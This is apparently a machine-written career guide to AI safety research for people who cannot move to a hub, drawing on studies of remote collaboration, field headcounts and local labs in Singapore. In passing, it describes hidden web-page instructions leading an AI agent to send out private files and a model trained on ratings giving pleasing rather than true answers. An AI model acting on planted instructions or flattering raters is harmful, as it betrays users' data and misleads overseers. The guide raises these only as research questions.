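# AI safety research careers for people who cannot move to a research hub

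## Where AI safety research is done and why some people cannot move there

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Technical researchers study how these systems behave and how to make them less dangerous, while governance researchers work on the laws, standards and institutions that could restrain AI developers and users. Most organisations that do this work full time are in a few cities, chiefly around San Francisco Bay and in London. Many capable people cannot move to either place, so they have to build a research career where they live or give up on having one.

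*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, places technical work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. An empirical researcher might design a test for some dangerous behaviour, run it on a current model and try a remedy. A theoretical researcher proves theorems or builds mathematical frameworks about systems that do not exist yet. The approaches the guide lists include interpretability (working out why an AI system does what it does, in terms people can understand), robustness (making sure a system still behaves as intended on unfamiliar inputs) and control (preventing harm from a system even if it is unsafe).

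Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that the word refers to a system's motives, not its knowledge or morals. An aligned system could be too stupid to carry out its task, or it could run a phishing campaign for a criminal who asked for one.

People in the field disagree about how much of their own work counts as AI safety research. *PSA*, a short forum post from June 2026, listed the few groups and individuals that its two authors believed were working directly on the alignment of superintelligent AI: the Alignment Research Center, probably one newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered researchers at universities or on their own. One commenter objected that a few hundred people do direct alignment work if the count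 includes research on current models, such as interpretability and better methods of supervision. The disagreement is about whether lessons from today's models will apply to far more capable ones, and nobody can settle that yet. The broader definition is more practical for someone planning a career, because the narrow one leaves very few jobs anywhere in the world.

Most of the money and people in AI go to capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. The difference between capabilities and safety research matters to newcomers because both require many of the same skills, and the only AI jobs in a city without a safety organisation may be in capabilities. 80,000 Hours considers the risk of doing harm, including while training for the field, the most important drawback of a career in AI safety research.

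### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one person working full time, or two people working half time. The same author estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022.

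The author searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety. The technical list had 70 organisations, 67 of them still active in 2025, with 604 full-time-equivalent staff between them. The UK's AI Security Institute had the largest technical staff on the list, at 50, followed by Anthropic at 40. The curve fitted to the number of technical staff rises by 21% a year.

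Readers of the analysis pointed out that it undercounts some groups and overcounts others. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, noted that the method counts people at AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who do the same research without using the label. The commenter estimated that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed in the table, and added that many Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, said the table lists 25 people there, although only perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerns the risks in question. The author broadly accepted both points.

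The rise from 400 to 1,100 probably overstates the field's growth as well. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for almost 300 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in the table, yet the estimate for 2022 was 100. Some of these organisations have hired since then, but a wider search very likely explains part of the gap.

Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives a partial update, based on a count by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the figure too low and declined to supply their own.

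Glass.ai counted 119 people at Anthropic, about three times the technical staff that the 2025 analysis gives for the company. Some of the difference comes from Glass.ai's deliberately broad definition, which included people doing security work, fellows on temporary contracts and people who look for bugs in return for rewards. Hiring may also explain some of it. From all these numbers, a fair estimate is that dedicated organisations employ somewhat more than a thousand people. The total would be a good deal higher if it included academics who work on the same problems under other names.

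### Where they work

A research hub is a city where many AI safety organisations, funders and researchers work close together. 80,000 Hours names the San Francisco Bay Area and London as the main ones, with further openings near strong universities in Oxford, New York, Pittsburgh and Boston, and says many research labs increasingly allow remote work. Governance work has to happen near the people who make the rules, so its hubs are Washington for American federal policy and Brussels for European law. The European AI Office in Brussels is the largest employer in the non-technical table of the 2025 analysis, with 50 people.

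Published research is more spread out than the organisations are. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, estimates in *The state of global AI safety research* that about 30,000 articles related to AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research.

| Authors from | Share of all AI safety articles, 2017–2022 | Share of the most-cited tenth |
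|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 58% |
| Europe | 19% | 15% |
| China | 12% | 20% |

At least 29% of the articles therefore had authors from none of these three places, or authors whose nationality the database does not record. The figures exclude articles without an English title or abstract, which may lower the Chinese share in particular. They also stop in 2022, and safety papers have since made up a growing share of the papers at the main machine-learning conferences.

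ETO uses a much broader definition of safety than the 2025 staff count does. Its prominent clusters of articles include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (attacks that corrupt the data a model learns from). Much of this is not research on catastrophic risk, but it means that people with relevant methods work at a great many universities, and someone who cannot move may well live near some of them. The staff count also includes university groups such as Sharon Li's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, each listed with 10 people, the same number as the well-known Berkeley centre.

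Britain has become more important in AI safety research since its government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023. The institute describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express in May 2026, it has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. The leader of its team of simulated attackers is an American who chose London over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with drawing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. They also stress that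 its position is fragile because it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

For people outside Britain, similar institutes abroad may matter more than the British one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count such bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and The Indian Express also lists Australia, Canada, China, India and Singapore. A researcher in Tokyo or Ottawa now has a possible national employer that did not exist a few years ago. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain's technology secretary said in April 2026 that the country would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. The UK government also launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million whose backers include Canada's safety institute.

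Even so, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, finds that the United States and China are still extending their lead in producing and attracting top AI researchers of all kinds, while the rest of Asia rises and Europe falters.

### Who cannot move, and for how long

Distance from a hub matters partly because employers prefer candidates they know personally or through colleagues. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fixed-term programme pairing newcomers with an experienced researcher on one project, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their organisations were short of senior people to supervise juniors and could not risk hiring mistakes, so they relied most on having worked with a candidate directly or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Credentials, interviews and even publications counted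 for less. The interviews give impressions rather than statistics, but they explain why so much career advice starts by recommending a move to a hub.

Four obstacles commonly stand in the way. The cases that illustrate them here are invented.

Immigration rules can stop people from moving even when nothing else prevents it. If a non-profit in Berkeley offers a job to an engineer in Lagos, she can start only if the employer sponsors a visa and the authorities grant it. In AI governance, some government posts also require citizenship or a security clearance.

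Family and care duties can keep people from moving even more than visa rules do. A father in Warsaw who shares custody of a nine-year-old can spend six weeks of the summer in London, but he cannot live there without giving up his share of the child's everyday care.

Moving to a hub is hardest to afford before the first job. Many people could afford to move once they had an offer, because pay in the hubs is high. 80,000 Hours gives a median of $222,000 for Bay Area software engineers in 2020, and it expects safety researchers at companies and non-profits to earn competitive wages. But it also warns that preparation may take several years, and a graduate in Manila who still needs a year of study and unpaid projects would have to pay Californian rent without that salary.

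An established mid-career life is the obstacle that outsiders most easily dismiss, because no rule forbids the move. A 45-year-old security engineer in Munich, for example, might have a mortgage, two children at school and a husband who is qualified to practise law only in Germany. She could get a visa and pay for the flights, but much of the burden would fall on her husband and children. The field loses out too, because the organisations that MATS Research interviewed most wanted experienced people who need little supervision, and such people often have settled lives.

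A career plan depends more on how long the obstacle to moving will last than on its cause. If the engineer in Munich decides that she will never move, her plan has to rely on a local employer or a permanent remote post, funders who pay people in her country, and collaborators who will still be available in ten years.

The engineer in Lagos and the graduate in Manila cannot move yet, so their best option is to build up credentials that will count abroad, such as publications, a degree that foreign universities recognise, and a reference from a researcher known to employers in the hubs. They should also be cautious about taking on commitments at home that would be hard to leave.

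The father in Warsaw can leave home, but only for weeks or a few months at a time. He should use that time for what he cannot get remotely, above all working beside someone whose judgement employers trust. Interviewees told MATS Research that even a three-month project is often too short to show whether a researcher can work independently. A short stay is therefore likely to count for more if the collaboration starts before he travels and continues after he returns.

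People can misjudge which of these situations they are in, and their situation can change. Children grow up, a visa refusal can turn a one-year delay into five years, and a new institute can open in the next city. A plan that would still make sense if they never moved is safer.

On the local route, a person first joins a nearby related-field group, meaning a research group whose main subject is not AI safety but whose methods or problems overlap with it, such as robustness, interpretability or human-robot interaction. There they build career capital, meaning the skills, publications, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work possible. Then they shift towards alignment by changing their research questions, taking on an outside collaborator, or moving to a new employer. 80,000 Hours gives some support to the first step, since it considers much academic work without a safety label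 highly valuable, including studies of interpretability, of inputs designed to fool a model, and of hidden backdoors. It has also seen exceptionally talented people switch to AI safety from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year, though most people should expect to need longer.

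## What researchers gain from working in a hub

A hub gives a newcomer supervision, tacit knowledge, news of jobs and projects, and a reputation with employers. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, so people mostly learn it by working beside someone who has it. Someone outside a hub can get part of all this over the internet, but some of these benefits are much easier to get that way than others.

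Researchers in a hub hear news that nobody posts online, such as a remark over lunch that a project needs another person. Job boards and a good deal of discussion about AI safety are public, so someone in Manila can read them as early as someone in Berkeley. In one forum thread, *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a participant counted 112 openings under AI safety and policy on the 80,000 Hours job board, of which 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London, and 35 were elsewhere or remote. Working in the same place also allows chance meetings. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, recall that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, whose 2005 paper showed the promise of mRNA technology, met by chance while taking turns at a photocopier. The same economists point out in VoxEU's *Disrupting science* that at least one person has to plan any contact online.

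Only some supervision works well remotely. A supervisor can read a draft or join a weekly video call from anywhere, but a lot of supervision consists of small corrections between meetings, when a student asks a quick question and the answer saves her three days of work. Remote students have to message or call with each question, so they ask fewer of them.

Tacit knowledge is the hardest thing to pick up from outside a hub. Experienced researchers can tell which of several possible experiments deserves a month and when a surprising result is probably a bug, but they rarely write these judgements down, and their papers leave out most failed attempts. A newcomer learns by watching them make decisions and by having them step in when she is about to waste a week.

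A researcher's reputation depends on who has seen her work. Anyone can read her papers and code, but the MATS Research interviews showed that employers put more trust in a colleague's recommendation. A remote researcher therefore needs at least one person known to employers who can vouch for her. That person can live anywhere, but it is hard to work together closely enough for the recommendation to be informative.

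### Feedback to junior staff

Some of the best evidence on supervision comes from outside safety research. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a large American online retailer between 2019 and 2024. Colleagues must review an engineer's code before it goes live, and their written comments show how much guidance each engineer gets.

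Before the pandemic, some teams at the company's headquarters sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers whose whole team sat together received 23.9% more comments on each program. When the offices closed in 2020 and everybody worked from home, most of this advantage disappeared. The economists compared how feedback changed in the two kinds of team, and estimate that sitting near teammates increases it by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per program. Comments from people outside the team showed no such difference, so the teams in one building probably didn't just have work that needed more review.

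Junior engineers gained the most from sitting near their teammates. When the offices closed, young engineers whose teams had sat together lost about two and a half more comments per program than young engineers on the other teams, and recent hires lost about two more. Women lost 3.7 and men 1.0. The economists detected no effect among engineers who were neither young nor new to the company. Roughly half of the extra feedback came from follow-up exchanges, because engineers who sat near their teammates asked more questions about the comments they received.

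More feedback also went with better code. After the company began to require three days a week in the office, engineers whose team was all in one city became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than engineers on scattered teams. This is a large improvement, since such bugs occurred in only 3.5% of programs on average. Engineers who had spent longer on teams that worked in the same place still wrote better code after everyone had switched to working from home. In a 2023 version of the paper, Emanuel and colleagues reported that proximity held back pay rises at first but increased them in the long run. This is encouraging for somebody who can spend only a limited period near good colleagues, because she keeps what she learns after she leaves.

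Senior engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, since helping juniors takes time. AI safety organisations are already short of people who can supervise, so this trade-off may be harder for them than for a retailer.

Emanuel and colleagues also found that a ten-minute walk between teammates' buildings reduced feedback as much as being several states away. When even one teammate was in another building, those who still sat together exchanged 14.5% less feedback, probably because the whole team moved its meetings to video. A small organisation in Berkeley that hires one remote junior may therefore slow its other juniors' learning too, which is a reason to turn down even good remote candidates. A team that already meets by video has less to lose, and a remote newcomer may find it easier to join one.

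All this evidence comes from one company, whose engineers were building a shopping website, where it is usually clear what a program should do. Researchers often do not know what they should build, so they may lose more from distance than these engineers did.

### Distance and original ideas

Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, published in *Nature*, studied 20 million journal articles from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020. They identified each author's or inventor's city and measured the average distance between the members of each team. They call a team onsite if everyone is in the same city, and remote otherwise. Two researchers at different universities in Pittsburgh therefore count as onsite, while a researcher in Pittsburgh and another in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 916 km away, count as remote.

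To judge how original a paper was, they used a measure called the disruption score. It sorts later papers into three groups:

- *a* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references;
- *b* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references;
- *c* is the number that cite its references but not the paper.

The score is then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

and it can be anything from −1 to 1. The reasoning behind it is that a real breakthrough makes earlier work obsolete, so later authors cite the breakthrough and stop citing what came before. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome, which added to a large body of earlier work, scores −0.017. Lin and colleagues count a paper as disruptive if its score is above zero, which happens whenever *a* is larger than *b*.

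The share of disruptive papers falls from 28% for onsite teams to 22% for teams whose members are on average more than 600 km apart. For patents, it falls from 67% to 55%. But remote teams also differ from onsite teams in their fields, their size, the decade they worked in and the experience of their members. When the researchers controlled for these differences and compared each author's onsite work with the same author's remote work, the shares were 20.4% onsite and 19.5% remote for papers, and 58.2% and 56.5% for patents. Most of the original difference therefore had little to do with distance. The remaining difference is about one disruptive paper in every hundred, which is too small to determine where someone should live.

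By contrast, papers whose authors are further apart receive more citations on average in their first five years. A researcher who cannot move has no reason to think her remote work will go unread.

### Who gets to shape the research

In the same study, Lin and colleagues compared what scientists did in onsite teams with what the same people did in remote teams, which matters more for junior researchers than the disruption score. They used 89,575 statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* in which authors reported who did what.

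| Task | Share who did it in onsite teams | Share who did it in remote teams |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

So scientists on remote teams did about as much experimental work as before, but had less say in what the project was about. The researchers also measured how often both members of a pair of co-authors had helped conceive the research. In onsite teams, both had done so about 34% of the time, regardless of the gap in their standing, as measured by citations. In remote teams, the figure was 33% when both had equally many citations, but fell to 23% when one had ten thousand times as many as the other.

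Few newcomers will work with someone that much better known. The researchers fitted a straight line through these results, which means the chance would be about 28% for a junior author with 50 citations and a senior one with 5,000. They also mention a possible reason that onsite teams show no such drop, which is that many of these pairs are probably students and their own advisers, who would be planning projects together anyway.

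Even a moderate drop matters at the start of a career. A junior who joins a distant project is more likely to end up running experiments that other people designed. She can learn useful techniques this way, but she gets less practice in choosing questions and so misses some tacit knowledge. Her senior co-author also sees less of her judgement, so she misses some reputation with employers, who want evidence that a candidate can work independently. She can guard against this by agreeing before the project starts that she will help plan the research. Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the study, argued to Katherine Wright of *Physics Magazine* that young researchers need regular meetings in person, and therefore more open immigration policies.

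How far these results apply to AI safety is uncertain. The four journals publish mostly natural science, and the larger dataset leaves out conference papers, which make up much of machine-learning research.

Lin and colleagues measured how far authors were from each other, not how far they were from Silicon Valley, so their study is not evidence for hubs. Three researchers who share a laboratory in Warsaw count as an onsite team, while a Berkeley researcher who works only with colleagues in London is part of a remote one. The results support having close collaborators nearby, wherever that is. Someone who cannot move therefore has reason to look for a good local group before seeking a remote position in a famous one.

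### Doubts about the disruption score

Several researchers dispute that the disruption score measures originality at all. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, the sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reanalysed data from another study, on ageing scientists, that used the same score. They found that the two most "disruptive" countries were Iraq, where 57.5% of articles scored above zero, and Nigeria, with 56%. China came 66th, with 26.9%. High scores were most common in countries with small or poorly funded research systems. They suggest that the score may pick up local citation habits, such as citing papers from one's own country instead of well-known foreign ones.

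It takes little to score above zero. Suppose only three papers ever cite an article or its references. If two cite the article alone and the third cites it together with one of its references, the article scores 0.33. By Lin, Frey and Wu's standard, more than a fifth of all papers are disruptive, and "breakthrough" is too strong a word for most of them. In the study's favour, they found the same pattern with a different measure, based on whether a paper introduced a new scientific concept or a patent opened a new category of technology.

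The number of references in a paper also affects its score. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) advise anyone who uses the measure to control for this number, but Lin, Frey and Wu do not list it among their controls.

A related dispute appeared in *Nature* in August 2026, over the well-known finding that science has become less disruptive since the 1950s. Vincent Holst and colleagues in Belgium claimed that faulty databases explain most of this finding. According to VUB (2026), the Brussels university where Holst works, references are more often missing from the records of older papers, which makes those papers look exceptionally original. The Economist reports that Holst's group checked a random sample of papers listed as having no references and found that 93% did have some. The researchers who made the original finding replied the same day. According to INSEAD, the business school where one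 of them works, they still found a large decline when they used their critics' data and methods.

The argument is about change over time, but it also affects the comparison between onsite and remote teams, because teams worked within one city more often in earlier decades. If old onsite papers have missing references, they will seem more original than they were, and remote teams will look worse by comparison. Controlling for the period should remove much of this error, which is another reason to prefer the smaller gap (20.4% against 19.5%) to the larger one. These criticisms do not affect the findings about who conceives the research, which do not use the disruption score.

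### Remote teams since 2010

Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the *Nature* study, had reached a more hopeful result in a 2022 working paper with Chen and colleagues. They followed research teams that published together in several years and looked at what happened when some members moved to another institution. They used a stricter standard, counting research as disruptive only if its disruption score was in the top tenth. After a team split up, its chance of producing disruptive research in a given year fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points, from about 10%. By the fourth year, it had fallen by more than two points.

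But splitting up made teams less disruptive only until about 2010. The economists found no statistically significant effect for the 2010s as a whole, and a small positive effect after 2015. They think better technology explains the change, since Zoom, Google Drive, Slack and Overleaf (an online editor for scientific papers) all appeared after 2010. They also found that splitting up did less harm in countries with more broadband connections per person, although the statistical support for this is weak.

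This is hard to reconcile with the later study, in which remote teams do worse in every period. The two studies define "remote" and "disruptive" differently. Also, papers published after 2015 had had little time to collect citations, so the newest estimates are the least reliable. The safest reading is that distance now does an established team little harm, and perhaps none.

That reading may not apply to newcomers, because the people in the 2022 study already knew each other. Most of the teams that changed had started at one institution and moved apart after the members had learnt how their colleagues thought. Someone who has never met her collaborators lacks that knowledge. If she can visit them once, the start of the project is probably the best time.

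Distant teams attract more citations, but this is more likely because already successful researchers find it easier to attract partners in other cities than because distance itself helps. In the same study, when members of an existing team moved apart, the team's papers received about 6% fewer citations than before.

The economists also report in VoxEU that since 2010, the whole team has benefited when one member moves to a higher-ranked institution. Before then, a team that split up became less disruptive even if the departing member joined a better university. The economists suggest that a researcher picks up ideas from new colleagues and passes them on to old ones. If so, a group in Lagos or Manila gains something when one of its members leaves for a hub, provided they keep working together.

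### What happens to talented people who stay

Studies of collaboration compare people who already have research careers. To see how much a person's country matters before that, *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Every participant in a given year gets the same problems, so Agarwal and Gaule could compare teenagers from different countries who had shown the same ability.

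Participants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers than participants from high-income countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. The gap in papers was about 19% for participants from lower-middle-income countries and 8% for those from upper-middle-income countries.

Much of the shortfall in papers comes from people who never became mathematicians. Participants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics, a big difference when only 22% of all participants got one. Medal winners from poorer countries were also less likely to work in university mathematics, and the economists found no sign that they had gone into other academic fields or visible industry jobs instead. The 34% therefore reflects fewer people doing research and possibly less research from each person who does.

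Agarwal and Gaule do not claim to know the cause. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and families there may need a graduate to earn money quickly. But teenagers there may also train harder for the contest, or enter it to win a university place and have less interest in mathematics for its own sake. In either case, students with equal scores would not necessarily be equally promising as researchers.

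The two economists then studied medal winners who emigrated, working with Ina Ganguli and Geoff Smith. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they report that those who moved to the United States were four to six times as productive as those who stayed at home, after allowing for Olympiad scores. Those who moved to Britain were more than twice as productive.

These numbers are striking, but they don't mean that a researcher who moves will produce five times as much. Imagine two medal winners from Hanoi with the same score. One has wanted to be a mathematician since she was twelve and wins a place at Princeton. The other prefers programming, stays in Vietnam and joins a bank. He publishes nothing, which lowers the average for people who stayed, but Princeton would not have made him a mathematician if he did not want to be one. Comparing people with the same Olympiad score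 accounts for how well they solved problems at 17, but not for how much they wanted a research career or what an admissions committee later saw in her.

The economists' breakdown supports part of this explanation. Emigrants to the United States were more likely to choose an academic career, which accounts for some of their advantage. But even among people who became academic mathematicians, these emigrants published more than those who stayed. Some of that gap may still be selection, because American universities admit and hire the candidates they consider strongest. The rest is presumably the benefit of good supervisors, strong colleagues and better funding.

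Money also affects who leaves. Among recent Olympiad participants from developing countries, 66% told the researchers that they dreamed of studying in the United States, but only 25% did. The researchers identify the cost of study as a key obstacle. Many of the people who stayed had therefore wanted to go, so staying is not always a sign of less ambition.

Part of the advantage comes from choosing a research career, so it doesn't apply to someone who has already decided to do AI safety research. The remaining part is real but unknown in size, and it is probably largest for people in countries with weak universities. Someone in Munich or Toronto who can join a good department at home has much less to gain from emigrating than someone whose country has no such department. Agarwal and Gaule counted publications only up to 2015, so most of the careers in their study developed before remote work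 became as easy as it is now.

### What AI safety researchers think about co-location

There is very little direct evidence on co-location in AI safety beyond the results of remote training programmes, so people in the field argue mostly from experience. The thread *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* contains the main positions.

A member of the three-person team that ran LessWrong, a forum where people discuss alignment, had once looked for remote alignment work but then changed their mind. They wrote that working remotely had made almost no difference most of the time at their previous job in a technology company, because managers planned projects every quarter and everyone knew what to do. They thought the LessWrong team could perhaps work remotely at a loss of 30–40% if it only developed features for its website. But the team spent much of its time working out what to do, and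 found being in one room far better for that. The writer believed that most alignment organisations were in a similar position, since they are small and the field has not yet agreed on its basic methods.

This is one person's impression, and the 30–40% is a guess. Still, it fits the finding that scientists who work at a distance are less involved in conceiving research but about equally involved in carrying out experiments. A remote researcher can expect fewer difficulties if her task is clear from the start, such as repeating a published experiment on a newer model, than if she and her colleagues still have to find a question.

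Another participant in the thread countered that if alignment is the most important problem in history, organisations should be more willing to hire people who cannot move, because willingness to relocate is a poor indicator of how good someone is at alignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, wrote that it was already open to remote work and had taken on one fully remote fellow the year before. Another participant had heard that FAR AI, a research non-profit based in the Bay Area, was also friendly to remote work.

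## Joining a local research group in a related field

A newcomer who can't move can still work alongside experienced researchers if there is a good group in a related field nearby. She has to recognise for herself how the group's work overlaps with AI safety, judge whether joining would help her, and find out how the group takes people on.

### Fields that overlap with AI safety

The table lists six related fields, each with a safety problem it bears on and an example question that a newcomer could start on with a small budget.

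| Field | Safety problem | Research question |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Telling whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones | When a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer, can researchers detect the hint's influence inside the model even if the written explanation leaves it out? |
| Adversarial robustness (coping with inputs that someone designed to fool the system) | Keeping safeguards working when people try to get around them | Does training a model to resist one kind of trick also protect it against a kind that was not in the training? |
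| Human-robot interaction | Working out what people want, and preventing them from trusting a machine too much | After a robot succeeds at ten easy tasks, do people stop checking it on a hard one? |
| Formal verification (proving that a system obeys an exact rule) | Getting guarantees where tests could miss a rare failure | Can researchers prove that an AI agent's software never changes files outside one folder, whatever the model's output? |
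| Security | Limiting the damage that a hijacked or misbehaving system can do | How often do hidden instructions on a web page make an AI agent send out private files, and which restrictions prevent it? |
| Evaluation of language models | Finding dangerous abilities and behaviour before release | Does a model refuse harmful requests less often when they mix Malay and English? |

Researchers in human-robot interaction have worked for years on a problem that is central to alignment. Engineers often cannot write down everything they want a robot to do, so they have it infer the goal from human behaviour. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, takes a record of a person's actions and searches for a reward function (a rule that scores every outcome) under which those actions would have been the best choice.

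Many reward functions fit the same actions. A driver who stays at 50 km/h may want to obey the law, save fuel or let a baby sleep in the back seat, and which goal the program infers matters only when the car reaches a motorway, where those goals lead to different speeds. Even a function that gives every outcome the same score fits, because then no action is better than any other. Alignment researchers meet the same problem when they train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. A model that gives true answers and a model that gives answers the raters like to hear can score equally well in training, and then behave differently when nobody can check the facts.

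Formal verification overlaps with safety more narrowly. Researchers in this field prove that programs follow exactly stated rules, such as never writing outside one folder. Nobody can state "give honest advice" that precisely, and the largest neural networks are far too big for most proof methods. The field is therefore most useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that decides which files and commands an AI agent may use.

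One university department can cover several of these fields. The *Faculty* page of NUS AI Lab at the National University of Singapore, for example, lists one professor who links formal methods with AI, another who studies robust machine learning and a third who works on human-robot interaction. Searching staff pages for the names of related fields works better than searching for "AI safety", which would miss most of these people.

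### How much safety research comes from outside safety organisations

A project published in 2026 gives some idea of how common safety research has become in ordinary machine learning. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the field's main conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

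The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which takes place late in the year.

The project also searched the safety papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable full text did. By the project's estimate, the search missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would add fewer than 20 papers.

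Roughly five in six of the 2026 papers (804) had no visible connection to the organisations and funders that people usually mean by "the AI safety field". This is good news for someone who lives far from all of them. Some of those papers probably came from technology companies, or from university safety groups that were not on the list, so we can't assume that related-field groups wrote them all.

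The percentages depend on where one language model drew the line between safety and neighbouring fields, which the study acknowledges is fuzzy. The same model classified papers from every year, so a generous definition would have raised the early figures as well as the late ones. The figures could still exaggerate the growth if researchers now mention safety in abstracts for work they would once have described without it. The study does not score how much each paper matters for catastrophic risk, because language models proved bad at judging this.

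Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness with 298 and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) with 286. These four make up almost three-quarters of the total. Scheming and deception has 34, control has 9, and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them) has 5.

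The numbers are small partly because much safety research appears only in preprints, workshops, reports and blog posts, which the project did not count. The project also gave each paper just one topic, so some work on control may be listed under monitoring, which has 53 papers. Even so, a newcomer who wants to work on interpretability or robustness has a fair chance of finding an academic supervisor nearby, while one who wants to work on control will probably need a collaborator elsewhere.

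### What a career guide recommended in Singapore

EA Singapore, a local effective altruism group, published a guide to technical alignment careers for people living in Singapore, probably at about the same time as its *Singapore AI Policy Career Guide* (Yi-Yang and Tan, 2021). The technical guide's author was not an AI researcher, spent about 100 hours on the whole project and held two formal interviews, so the guide is more useful as an example of how to search a city for laboratories than as an expert ranking of them.

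The author advised people in Singapore who could do AI research abroad to consider leaving, because they would probably achieve more elsewhere. Singapore had only 16 of the top 1% of AI publications in 2019, against 1,897 for the United States, 314 for the European Union and 226 for China. Its researchers also concentrated on near-term uses of AI and on current techniques, which would be a weakness if alignment needs new ideas about how intelligence works.

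The guide's last point against Singapore was that universities struggled to attract local computer science graduates into doctorates because private employers paid so well. This makes it harder to build up the field, but it may help individual applicants by reducing competition for places.

The guide advised people who could not move to instead join an existing group whose work was at least tangentially related to alignment, and it recommended three such groups.

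#### CLeAR

The author thought the Collaborative, Learning, and Adaptive Robots group (CLeAR) at NUS especially promising. Harold Soh led the group, which had three postdoctoral researchers and five PhD students. Applicants needed a background in machine learning, decision theory, probability and linear algebra, and a real interest in robots, not just in computer vision.

Soh still runs the group, and his NUS profile, *Harold SOH Soon Hong*, now lists him as an associate professor and associate director of the university's AI lab. He has published on how people's trust in a robot carries over from one task to another, and on a more efficient method for inverse reinforcement learning. In 2023 the group published a NeurIPS paper on making generative models forget things they had learnt, which is one possible way to remove dangerous knowledge.

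CLeAR Lab's *Open Positions* notice invites applications for 2026 from postdoctoral researchers and research assistants. Two of the listed topics, reward learning and preference inference, are close to alignment. Postdoctoral applicants who want to work on trustworthy robot systems must have experience with physical robots, not only simulations. Research assistants must be technically strong and willing to work with hardware, but they do not need publications to apply.

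How to join CLeAR Lab depends on the applicant's status. According to the lab's *About CLeAR*, postdoctoral researchers and assistants apply by emailing Soh a CV and a short letter. A committee decides on PhD places, so a professor cannot promise one. Students from other universities usually cannot join as interns unless they are on an official exchange. An assistant's job is therefore the most direct route for someone who already has a degree and lives in Singapore.

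#### The Ubicomp Lab

The NUS Ubicomp Lab, under Brian Lim, combined explainable AI with the study of how people use computers, mostly for healthcare and smart cities. NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* says that developers often simplify an explanation by showing fewer of the factors behind a decision, which can misrepresent the model. In 2020, Lim was looking for explanations that take less effort to read but are still faithful to the model. An explanation that is easy to follow but wrong would be a serious problem for anyone supervising a powerful system.

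The lab's work also overlaps with security. NUS's *Brian Lim Youliang* profile lists a 2021 paper on model inversion attacks that exploit a model's explanations. Model inversion reconstructs private data from a model's outputs. The profile lists no papers after 2022, so an applicant has to look elsewhere to see what the lab does now. Bai, a PhD student in the lab, works on explainable AI and on how people and AI systems can improve each other's performance, which suggests the lab's direction has changed little.

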